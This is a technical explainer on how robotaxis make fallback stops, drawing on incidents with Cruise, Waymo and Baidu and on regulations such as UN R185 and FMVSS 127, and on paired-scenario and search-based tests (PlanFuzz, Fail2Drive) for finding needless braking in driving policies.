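A fallback stop is one a vehicle makes because its software determines that it cannot continue. The sudden shutdowns that hurt some robotaxi test drivers are an extreme form, because the vehicle cannot select where to stop. More often, the vehicle's sensors and steering still work, and where it stops then matters as much as how hard it brakes.

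### What sets off a fallback stop and how it can end

A sensor or computer may fail, or the vehicle may lose contact with the company's servers. The vehicle may reach the edge of its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. The policy may also be too unsure of the scene to go on, for example because a ghost does not disappear as the vehicle gets closer. A vehicle that switches to a cautious controller above an uncertainty threshold can easily end up making this kind of stop.

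Stopping in the lane requires only working brakes, but it leaves the vehicle blocking the lane. Pulling over clears the lane, but the vehicle must first confirm that nobody is beside or beneath it.

A third option is to continue slowly to a safer place. The driver in the earlier example, approaching at 30 m/s, needed 120 m to stop for a stationary vehicle but would need a gap of only about 41 m to avoid hitting one moving at 15 m/s. If the sensors and steering still work, driving slowly to the next exit can therefore be much safer than stopping.

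The vehicle can also ask a remote operator what to do. If it stands still in the lane while it waits, this is also an in-lane stop, lasting until somebody answers.

### Why the rules speak of minimal risk

Standards call the intended end state a minimal risk condition because no stopping place is free of risk. Risk is judged relative to the vehicle's other options, so a stop in a live lane can qualify if everything else would have been worse. That makes sense when the steering has failed. But there is no limit on how risky the stop can be, so a developer whose vehicle can only stop in its lane could describe every such stop as minimal risk.

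Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It has two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the official approval of vehicles, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 leaves each country to decide what to take into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a late drafting proposal for the global version that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is weaker than "minimal" because it means only that the risk has fallen.

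The regulation leaves the choice of stopping place largely to the manufacturer. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, explains that the regulation sets no quantitative performance limits. Manufacturers instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, notes that the requirements cover when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. The guidance gives examples of end states ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

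The engineering body SAE submitted two papers in April 2026, while the text was still in draft. According to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach the end state, but not that it reached it in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. On that reading, a vehicle that stops just beyond a motorway ramp has successfully completed its fallback.

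China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, gives more direction. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle with no human fallback must switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Because the stopping place depends on the severity of the failure, a stop in a fast lane is harder to excuse if the vehicle can still steer.

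### Cruise, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up beneath it. After stopping, it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Understanding AI.

The collision triggered the pullover, which would have been a sound choice after a minor scrape. Legal Reader attributes the dragging to the vehicle's failure to detect her underneath, which led it to treat further driving as safe. The system was wrong without being unsure, so a rule that stops the vehicle whenever its uncertainty is high would probably not have helped. In principle, the system could have used her disappearance as evidence, because a person who was directly in front of the bumper a moment ago and is now nowhere in view is more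 likely to be under the vehicle than to have left.

Cruise later received a $500,000 fine for leaving the dragging out of its incident report. Investigators should ask for recordings that run until the vehicle's final stop, because a recording that ended at the first stop would have made this fallback look harmless.

The opposite error occurred in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. A teenager got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. The vehicle braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the vehicle off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise, though Waymo has not confirmed this.

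The draft global regulation required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the rule seems to assume such agents will be close by, when response times vary widely. The rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco but left the teenager's foot under the wheel. Staying put is still the better default, because a vehicle can do far more damage by driving off with someone beneath it than by waiting. But it is acceptable only if a person can quickly examine the scene and release the vehicle.

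### US 101, October 2025: stopping where there was no shoulder

A routing error sent a Waymo car onto the US 101 freeway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge on a rainy Saturday morning. Waymo had not qualified that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right lane about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

Four vehicles entered from the ramp and went round the stopped vehicle. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

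The vehicle's position made the stop especially dangerous. With the same reaction time and brakes as in that example, a driver who notices the vehicle only on reaching the end of the ramp can stop within 30 m only if travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) or less. The limit is lower on a wet road. A faster driver has to swerve into traffic already at freeway speed.

Nothing in Understanding AI's account suggests that the vehicle had lost the ability to sense its surroundings or steer, since it had just driven up the ramp. Continuing slowly to the next exit might therefore have been safer than stopping, depending on how far away the exit was and how well the software could handle freeway traffic. A vehicle that treats its operational design domain as a hard boundary does not compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing.

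A stop at another boundary lasted much longer. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that a Waymo had reached the edge of its service area because of roadworks, braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, blocking it. It stayed there for 45 minutes until it could be towed, and several cars had to swerve. If vehicles had arrived about every 28 seconds, as on US 101, nearly 100 drivers would have had to get round it.

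### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo vehicles stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

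If Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is right, its vehicles could navigate without signals, so Legal Reader's description of the stranded vehicles as unable to do so is too simple. The vehicles got stuck because the policy was unsure and the remote service could not keep up with requests. Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays, so an outsider cannot tell what share of the vehicles got stuck.

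Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment, as a precaution, and found that it worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to send vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This suits the problem well, because a vehicle at a dark junction has little evidence about what is wrong, while the company can see that hundreds of signals have failed together. But it also removes a human check. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a vehicle that confidently applied the four-way rule there would be wrong to do so.

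### Wuhan, March 2026

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some standing in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. About 100 vehicles stopped, roughly a tenth of the Wuhan fleet, which Singh puts at more than 1,000 in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

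Police reported no injuries from the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, though several outlets reported rear-end collisions. The Standard reported that the cars' doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

The police said only that a system failure caused the stoppage. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes it to a broken link between the vehicles and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. According to the column, some passengers waited nearly two hours and the in-car emergency button did not bring effective help. The column cites no technical report, but Internet Info Agency (2026) also quoted experts who suspected a communication fault.

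If that explanation is right, the vehicles had working cameras, brakes and steering, and stopping in a fast lane was a design choice. The same column reports that the final draft of China's national safety standard for automated driving requires the onboard system to handle a lost connection or failed remote help by itself. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the incident.

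*When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* reports that Cruise vehicles had already lost contact with company servers at least four times within a few months. In one case, nearly 60 vehicles lost contact at the same time.

### Separating doubt from faults

A driver who comes round a bend and finds a stationary robotaxi faces the same danger whatever stopped it. The developer needs to know the cause, because better perception will not repair a routing error and a better data link will not help a vehicle that cannot interpret a dark junction. Engineers can test each explanation by removing the suspected cause and repeating the situation:

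| Cause | Case | How to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the scene | San Francisco power cut | Supply the missing fact, such as "signals are out across the district", and see whether the vehicle drives on | More information on board, or a safer action while waiting |
| Routing fault | US 101 | Repeat the drive with freeway driving permitted | Check each route against the vehicle's permissions, and plan a way out if it strays |
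| Communication fault | Wuhan, probably | Cut the link on a clear test road | A pull-over that works without the link |
| Person not detected | Cruise | Give the software the person's true position and see whether it stays still | Track people who disappear close to the vehicle |

Causes can also act in sequence. In San Francisco, the vehicles sent requests because they were unsure, and slow replies turned short pauses into long ones. Fixing either problem would have reduced the blockage, so an investigator who stops at the first cause may miss the cheaper repair.

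None of these cases involved a documented error in distance, but depth ambiguity could cause the same kind of stop. For instance, low sun might leave a camera system unable to rule out an object in the lane. Moving forward slowly may then resolve the doubt, while standing still would not.

### Why many stops at once are worse than the same number apart

Suppose ten remote operators each need one minute per request. If 100 vehicles request help at well-spaced times, each stands still for a minute, for a total of 100 vehicle-minutes. If all 100 request help at once, the operators clear ten a minute, so the last ten vehicles wait nine minutes before anyone attends to them, and the total rises to 550 vehicle-minutes.

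A continuing emergency is even worse. If 15 requests arrive every minute and the operators can answer 10, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes.

Roads have a similar tipping point. If a three-lane road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour and each lane can carry 1,800, traffic can still get through when a stopped robotaxi blocks one lane, because the other two can carry 3,600. If a second robotaxi stops beside it, capacity falls to 1,800 and the queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute. Recovery trucks and ambulances then have to get through that queue. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular vehicles first. That is difficult for a remote service that handles each vehicle separately.

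Once traffic has slowed to a crawl, any drivers who hit stationary vehicles do so at lower speeds, so the worst collisions are likely in the first minutes. After that, the main danger is delaying people who urgently need help.

A rate of stops per mile does not reveal the risk of many vehicles stopping at once. If each of 1,000 vehicles makes one half-hour fallback stop a month, at random times, on average fewer than one is stopped at any moment. A hundred would practically never be stopped at once without a shared cause, such as a server failure, a software update or a power cut. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) says centralised cloud systems make robotaxi fleets especially vulnerable.

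### Checks for a reviewer

The reviewer should ask the developer for the best stopping place the vehicle can reach from each point on its routes, first with everything working and then with each major part failed. The reviewer should look most closely at ramps, bridges and bends without a shoulder, triggering a fallback just before such a place to see whether the vehicle drives past it before stopping. For non-emergency stops, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested two questions to Understanding AI: whether stopping there is lawful, and whether a taxi would stop there.

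The developer should set a time limit on how long the vehicle may stay stopped, and "until help arrives" is not a limit. At the traffic flow and failure rate assumed earlier for a stop in a live lane, the chance of a crash reaches 1% after half a minute, so a developer who accepts that risk has half a minute to move the vehicle or get an answer. The vehicle can stay much longer on a quiet side street, so the limit should depend on traffic and visibility.

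After any contact, the vehicle should account for every person it had detected nearby before it moves again, and an empty camera view should not be enough. A reviewer can put a dummy under a test vehicle and check that the vehicle stays still, then put one under a wheel and time how long remote staff take to notice and respond. The vehicle should also account for its passengers, since someone may be climbing out when it starts to pull over.

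To test how the vehicle copes with slow remote help, the reviewer should repeat the same stop with the reply delayed by ten seconds, by a minute and indefinitely, and then with the link cut. If no reply comes in time, the vehicle needs to act on its own, such as by clearing the junction and parking. It should also ask for help early. At 50 km/h, a request sent 100 m before a dark junction gives the operator about seven seconds before the vehicle arrives.

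The developer should show the expected waiting time when a tenth of the fleet or more requests help at the same time, and name every server or service whose loss could stop many vehicles. The same exercise should cover how people on the scene deal with a stopped vehicle. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and Legal Reader reports that police moved it without much delay because they had been trained to do so. A reviewer can time how long an officer with only the standard training takes to move a vehicle that has lost its connection.

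## Writing scenarios that provoke the failure

A log can show that a policy once braked hard for no good reason, but engineers can't recreate the exact same traffic to see whether it would do so again. They therefore have to turn the suspected weakness into a scenario they can repeat and vary. Each harmless scenario also needs a nearly identical one with a real obstacle, because otherwise a policy could pass every test by ignoring everything.

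### From a suspicion to a test

The engineer first names the triggering condition, in ISO 21448's sense, in enough detail to build the scenario: "the car brakes when a bridge's shadow crosses its lane in low sun" rather than "the car brakes for shadows." Drivers' complaints are a good source of candidate conditions. Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026), an article for US truckers, mentions emergency brakes set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend.

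The next step is to choose what to vary. Distance, light, lateral offset, road curvature and speed all affect how easily the policy can make a mistake. The following vehicle's headway should also vary because it affects how dangerous the mistake is.

The engineer should define the expected behaviour before the first run, since almost any braking can look reasonable afterwards. The definition should allow a range of behaviour rather than a single path, because slowing down when unsure is often sensible.

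The two scenes in each pair have to be scored together. A policy that never brakes passes every harmless scene and fails every one with a real hazard, so it averages 50%. A policy that always brakes hard can get the same average. Neither policy passes any pairs, so the share of pairs passed is the better figure to report. It still needs a baseline, because a policy that braked at random in half of all scenes would pass about a quarter of the pairs.

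### A worked family: the sign and the lorry

In one example, the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a dark shape 150 m ahead. In the harmless scene, the shape is a sign hanging above the lane, and the road beneath it is empty. The partner scene is identical except that a dark lorry stands under the sign. In both, steady traffic in the next lane prevents the vehicle from steering round the shape. A second harmless scene puts the lorry on the hard shoulder, 40 cm clear of the lane, to detect a policy that brakes for any lorry near a sign.

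| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance at which the sign comes into view | 80, 110, 150, 200 m |
| Light | Noon, dusk, low sun ahead |
| Road | Straight, bend of 1,000 m radius, bend of 500 m radius |
| Speed | 20, 25, 30 m/s |
| Follower | None, car 2 s behind, car 1 s behind, motorcycle 0.7 s behind |
| Lorry | Absent, on the hard shoulder, in the centre of the lane, 1.5 m off-centre |

The first five rows give 432 settings, and the four lorry positions bring the total to 1,728 runs.

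The pass criteria depend on how close the vehicle has to be before the two scenes look different in its sensor data. Until then the policy receives almost the same input in both and will do almost the same thing, so the criteria must allow some behaviour that suits both. An engineer can estimate this distance by showing reviewers the recorded sensor data from each scene, frame by frame, and noting how far away the vehicle is when they can reliably tell the scenes apart.

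Suppose the answer at dusk is 60 m, and the policy needs half a second to start braking at 6 m/s². To stop within 60 m, its speed *v* must satisfy

0.5·*v* + *v*²/12 ≤ 60,

which gives 24 m/s at most. Slowing from 30 to 24 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes three seconds and 81 m, so the policy has to begin at least 141 m from the lorry. These numbers lead to the following criteria for a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s:

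| | Lane clear | Lorry in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Never harder than 2 m/s² | As hard as necessary |
| Speed | Loses at most 6 m/s and regains it within 10 s of passing the sign | Stops before reaching the lorry |
| Follower | Never has to brake harder than 3 m/s² | Suffers no worse an impact than behind the reference driver |
| Afterwards | Does not stop | Moves off once the lane is clear |

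The reference driver is a simple program that eases off to 24 m/s until the ambiguity is resolved at 60 m. It is included because some crashes are beyond any policy's control. The earlier calculation showed that a car one second behind is likely to hit a vehicle that makes a full stop, so a rear-end crash in the real scene does not prove that the policy drove badly.

The reference driver also helps when the sign comes into view late. If it becomes visible at 110 m, a vehicle that slows at 2 m/s² until the 60 m point is still travelling at 26.5 m/s there, and it hits the lorry at about 12 m/s. No policy can satisfy both columns in this case, so the test should compare impact speeds instead. If the vehicle is initially travelling at 20 m/s, it can stop within 60 m without slowing first, so any marked slowing for the sign counts as a failure.

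### Altering recorded events

A recorded event is often the best starting point because it contains a triggering condition that has already occurred on the road. The engineer rebuilds the scene and first checks that the policy brakes as it did in the log. If it does not, the copy has probably lost the feature that triggered the braking, and a pass would not show that the policy can handle the original event. It is worth adding a lorry, changing the light or moving the following vehicle closer only once the rebuilt scene reproduces the braking.

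*CounterScene* (2026) demonstrates such changes to the traffic behind. In one recorded scene, the method shortens the following vehicle's safety margin until a rear-end crash results. In another, it suppresses the following vehicle's normal braking. Only the first change is useful here, since drivers do follow too closely, whereas a crash caused by suppressed braking provides little evidence about the policy in front.

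Engineers can also edit the camera images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) studies networks that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The method removes the object that the written reasoning identifies as relevant, runs the network again and measures how far the path moves. It scales this movement for each model relative to the change caused by blanking the cameras. The same edit could remove a stopped lorry from a real recording to create a matching scene without the hazard. The editing may leave traces, so a careful tester would also erase and refill a patch of empty road and check that the policy does not react.

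### Sampling and guided search

A full grid soon becomes too large. Ten parameters with four values each give more than a million combinations. Random sampling is the simplest alternative, but it can miss rare failures. If a failure occupies 1% of the parameter space, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

Guided search uses the result of each run to choose the next. In three-hour trials, *SimADFuzz* (2024) found 24 distinct violations with its guided search and 14 with a random version.

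The search's definition of failure matters more than how fast the search runs. None of the search tools in that comparison found a speeding or red-light violation by InterFuser, a learned policy. *SimADFuzz* attributes this to cautious settings, including a speed limit of 5 m/s. A search for speeding will rate a very slow car as excellent. To find needless braking, the search has to reward it, for example by scoring each harmless scene on the car's hardest braking and how little time the vehicle behind had to respond.

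*Decictor* (2024) searches for a more suitable kind of failure, in which the vehicle abandons its best path for no good reason. It changes a scene in ways that should leave that path free and, if the vehicle abandons it anyway, reproduces the scene to confirm that the vehicle could still have driven it. The causes it found include predicting that a moving vehicle would be stationary and being too cautious about vehicles behind.

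*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moved everyday objects such as bins, benches and trees around the roadside, within official placement rules. It tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with its perception running, so perception errors could affect the driving. The search found arrangements that made Apollo break 15 of 24 traffic laws, and in most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed. However, one arrangement of bins led Apollo to mistake a red light for green.

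A guided search shows that a failure exists, but not how often drivers will encounter it. If a policy fails in 24 of 200 searched scenes, that 12% is not its failure rate on the road, because the search targeted scenes where failure was likely. Estimating the rate on the road requires scenes sampled in proportion to how often they occur in traffic.

### PlanFuzz: an early search for over-caution

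*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlanFuzz, a search tool built to find excessive caution. The paper treats excessive caution as a security problem, in which somebody stops a robotaxi by leaving cardboard boxes beside the road, but the method works just as well for accidental triggers.

Wan and colleagues first had to define when a stop is too cautious. They did this with planning invariants, each of which combines a driving situation, limits on the objects that the tool may add, and a behaviour that must not change. For a vehicle following its lane, the tool may add stationary objects only outside the lane, and the vehicle must keep driving. Added vehicles may follow behind it or drive elsewhere, as long as they are not heading for its path. Added pedestrians must stay off the road and show no intention of entering it. Wan and colleagues wrote invariants for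 eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

PlanFuzz places objects at random and then moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position. A box that lands in the lane, for instance, ends up just outside it. Because this makes every scene harmless, any stop is a failure.

The harder problem is guiding the search. A planner either stops or does not, so a run without a stop doesn't show how close the planner came to stopping. PlanFuzz uses the planner's source code to find the comparisons that lead to a stop command, then measures how far each one is from changing its result.

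Apollo's lane check keeps 0.4 m clear of any stationary obstacle and needs 2.11 m for the car. In a lane 2.7 m wide, a box touching the left edge from outside reduces the usable width to 2.3 m. A second box 30 cm beyond the right edge reduces it to 2.2 m, which is 9 cm more than the car needs. If the second box moves 10 cm closer, the width falls to 2.1 m and Apollo treats the empty lane as blocked. PlanFuzz favours scenes with less width to spare, then alters and recombines their objects, so the scenes get closer to making the car stop even while it is still driving.

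The tool found nine flaws across two versions of Apollo and one version of Autoware. Eight could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In one case, two bicycles parked off the road near a four-way stop kept Apollo waiting indefinitely, because it counted them as traffic that had arrived first. In another, Apollo gave up changing into an empty lane because a vehicle was following it closely.

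PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it sampled at random and 165 seconds when it did not enforce the limits on objects. A general-purpose tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. The comparison used starting scenes from which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so it probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat.

Wan and colleagues checked one Autoware flaw outside simulation by manually driving a car along a marked lane in a car park, with a box and a bin beside the lane. When they ran Autoware on the recording, its planner output a stop command in every frame.

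All three planners followed hand-written rules and received the exact positions of objects during the search, so the flaws came almost entirely from overcautious margins and rules, not from uncertainty about distance. Wan and colleagues warn that smaller margins could compromise safety, and suggest making them depend on speed. PlanFuzz would not detect this loss of safety, because its scenes contain no real obstacle for the planner to miss. A repair that made the planner ignore all stationary boxes would pass.

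### Testing learned planners

Planning invariants also apply to learned policies because they describe only the scene and the behaviour. The search signal can't be reused, since a network contains no readable comparison between a lane's width and a car's. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. An engineer without access to the network can use the planned deceleration instead. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s² as a box approaches the lane can guide the search well before the vehicle brakes hard.

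*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) applies a similar idea to end-to-end planners. It inserts an irrelevant object well clear of the vehicle's path and measures the change in the plan, which should be small. It also makes a relevant change, such as having the vehicle ahead brake, which should alter the plan. This second test catches a planner that reacts to nothing. When the method removes irrelevant objects, it leaves those near the edge of the path in place because they might matter, but much of the harm from depth ambiguity occurs there. The edits also change the planner's internal representation of objects, not the camera image, so they do not test whether the network would misjudge a distance.

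To find which object caused the braking, *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects from a simulated scene one at a time and reruns the drive each time. If removing a roadside bin prevents the braking, the bin was necessary for it. But if two bins are each enough to cause braking, removing only one changes nothing, and the engineer has to remove both.

The method uses PlanT 2.0, the planner that swerved for roadworks outside its lane, partly because its input is a list of objects, which can be changed in a controlled way. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who built the planner, note that doing the same with camera images or lidar points for end-to-end models is slow and difficult. This helps explain why so much of the detailed evidence comes from planners that receive perfect object positions.

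### Fail2Drive: harmless and real obstacles for learned models

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark that includes camera and lidar models. It has 200 short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and 17 new classes of scene. The routes form 100 pairs. One route in each pair contains something unfamiliar, and the other is a familiar version at the same place and in the same traffic. A rule-based driver with access to the true scene checks that each new scene is solvable.

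Five of the classes contain only things the vehicle should ignore. They are roadworks beside the road, roadworks in the opposite lane, objects that leave enough room to pass, crowds standing on the pavement, and pictures on advertisements or bus stops. The pictures include a walking child at two sizes, which is a good test of depth ambiguity.

Other classes contain real obstacles. In one, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the vehicle must stop and wait 60 seconds for the way to clear. In another, a wall blocks the road and usually has a photograph of a road printed on it.

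Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. On average, the share of routes completed successfully was 22.8% lower in the unfamiliar scenes. The four strongest models did much better with harmless objects than with unfamiliar obstacles in their lane. The scores below combine driving quality and success rate on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Harmless objects | Change from the same routes without them | Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane |
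|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 | −2.2% | 22.8 |
| SimLingo | 86.8 | −5.9% | 11.9 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 | −13.7% | 11.7 |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 | +4.1% | 11.4 |

All four models scored zero at the wall. Some of them may ignore harmless objects partly because they ignore unfamiliar objects in general, so the middle columns alone don't show that needless caution is nearly solved. The results for TransFuser++ give some support for this explanation. It had the best score with harmless objects but failed to detect obstacles that were plainly visible in its own lidar data.

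SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also showed some hesitation that the scores do not reflect, driving about 10% slower on average in the harmless scenes. PlanT 2.0 again swerved for roadworks beside the road, this time in closed-loop simulation. It also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, risking a collision with other vehicles.

Fail2Drive's pairs differ somewhat from those described above. They usually match a harmless scene with the same road with nothing on it, so they test whether the object disturbs the policy but not whether the policy would stop if the object were in its way. The benchmark's tools let users place any available object anywhere, so an engineer could add the missing scene by moving the same mailbox or roadworks into the lane. The engineer would also have to add a following vehicle and record its braking, since the published scores include neither. With about six pairs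 per class, results for a single class are only a rough guide, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to real roads.

### False-activation tests in braking rules

Regulators also test for needless braking, though only in emergency braking systems. The US standard, FMVSS 127, includes two false-activation tests, according to Boigon (2024), in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*. The system must not brake when the car drives over a steel trench plate or between two parked vehicles. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and light vans, requires manufacturers to design systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent.

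The US tests are sensible but narrow. A steel plate reflects radar strongly, and the parked cars test whether the system estimates the width of its path correctly. Neither reproduces a bridge's shadow, an overhead sign or a bend. The standard also contains tests with real obstacles, but these do not closely match the harmless ones. A manufacturer could tune a system to recognise steel plates and parked cars without making it much better at telling a sign from a lorry.

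The dispute over the standard concerns how early a system has to brake. The standard requires cars to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, whereas NHTSA's earlier rating tests went up to only 25 mph. At 8 m/s², stopping for a stationary vehicle takes about 8 m from 25 mph and 48 m from 62 mph. The system must therefore start braking about six times as far away, with much less detail about what is ahead.

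The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued in its petition that the standard "will induce new incremental rear-end collisions" because following drivers would not expect the braking. Boigon reports that Honda and Bosch also doubted that current sensors could identify objects far enough ahead to avoid contact and still limit false alarms. The US motoring organisation AAA and two sensor manufacturers supported the no-contact requirement.

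The carmakers' mechanism is plausible, since braking earlier on weaker evidence produces more false alarms unless the sensors improve. But the passages Boigon quotes contain no estimate of how many rear-end crashes would result. Any such crashes have to be weighed against those the standard prevents. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries each year. The sensor manufacturers had a commercial interest in strict requirements, and the carmakers had a commercial interest in looser ones.

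NHTSA replied in November 2024 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and removed some superfluous wording. NHTSA denied the petitioners' other requests, leaving the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month, and it was still paused in spring 2026.

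On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking requirements from 2029 to 1 September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 1 September 2032 for small-volume manufacturers. Some headlines, including that of NHTSA's own announcement, describe the deadline as already extended. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) explains that the current deadlines stand unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. The proposal would also clarify the permitted tolerances in test speeds and add checks that a system can detect its own malfunctions, as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports.

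The proposal does not settle the argument about rear-end crashes. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light, but these were missed hazards rather than false alarms. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA is inviting comments and data, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that proof of serious risk from unexpected braking might lead the agency to reconsider. Paired tests with a following vehicle could supply such evidence if the simulated follower reacts as a real driver would.

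## Simulating the manoeuvre and the traffic behind it

A simulated scenario can expose needless braking only if the sensor data leave a distance unclear to the policy and the driver behind reacts as people do. If the sensor data are too clean, the policy never brakes for a shadow. If the driver behind is unrealistic, dangerous hard braking can look harmless, or hard braking can look deadly even though any attentive driver would have avoided a crash.

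### Why true object positions hide the failure

Some simulators cannot show a planner braking for a shadow, because they give it the positions of the real objects around it. nuPlan, a planning simulator built on recorded traffic, works with planners that receive the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, according to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025).

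Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much this conceals in *Check Your Blind Spots*. They ran a simple braking controller through 465 drives in CARLA. With the true object positions, it missed no required braking and never braked hard unnecessarily. When it used positions estimated from camera images, it braked hard unnecessarily three to five times per drive. The perfect result with true positions is largely due to the set-up, because the study judged the braking against those same positions. But the controller's rules were identical in both cases, so the unnecessary braking came from the estimated positions.

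An engineer can add errors to the distances in a perfect object list. The errors should grow with the square of the distance and persist from one frame to the next, as pitch errors do. This tests how a planner responds to a wrong distance, but not whether the network would have got the distance wrong.

The simulation must supply the policy with images, and small flaws in them can change its decisions. Pham Cong and colleagues found that shifting recorded road images by a single pixel changed the controller's decision in about 1% of frames. A one-pixel error in a simulated image could therefore be enough to create or remove a braking event.

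### Where each simulator gets its distances

| Simulator | Source of distance | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Object list (nuPlan) | True positions | Planning errors only |
| Replayed sensor data | The real scene, from the recorded position | The decision to start braking |
| Game engine (CARLA) | Exact geometry of a hand-built world | The whole manoeuvre, if the images mislead the network as real ones do |
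| Re-projected images | An estimated depth map | Small departures from the recorded drive |
| Rebuilt scene | A 3D model fitted to many recorded frames | Larger departures, within the range the recording supports |
| Learned world model | No explicit distance | Any manoeuvre in principle, with no guarantee that the geometry is right |

Replayed sensor data preserve the ambiguity that a real camera captured, such as a shadow. An engineer can feed the frames to a policy and note when it first commands hard braking. The recording is much less useful after that, because the images don't change in response to the braking. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² would be 12 m behind its recorded position after two seconds, but the images would still show it approaching the shadow at the recorded speed.

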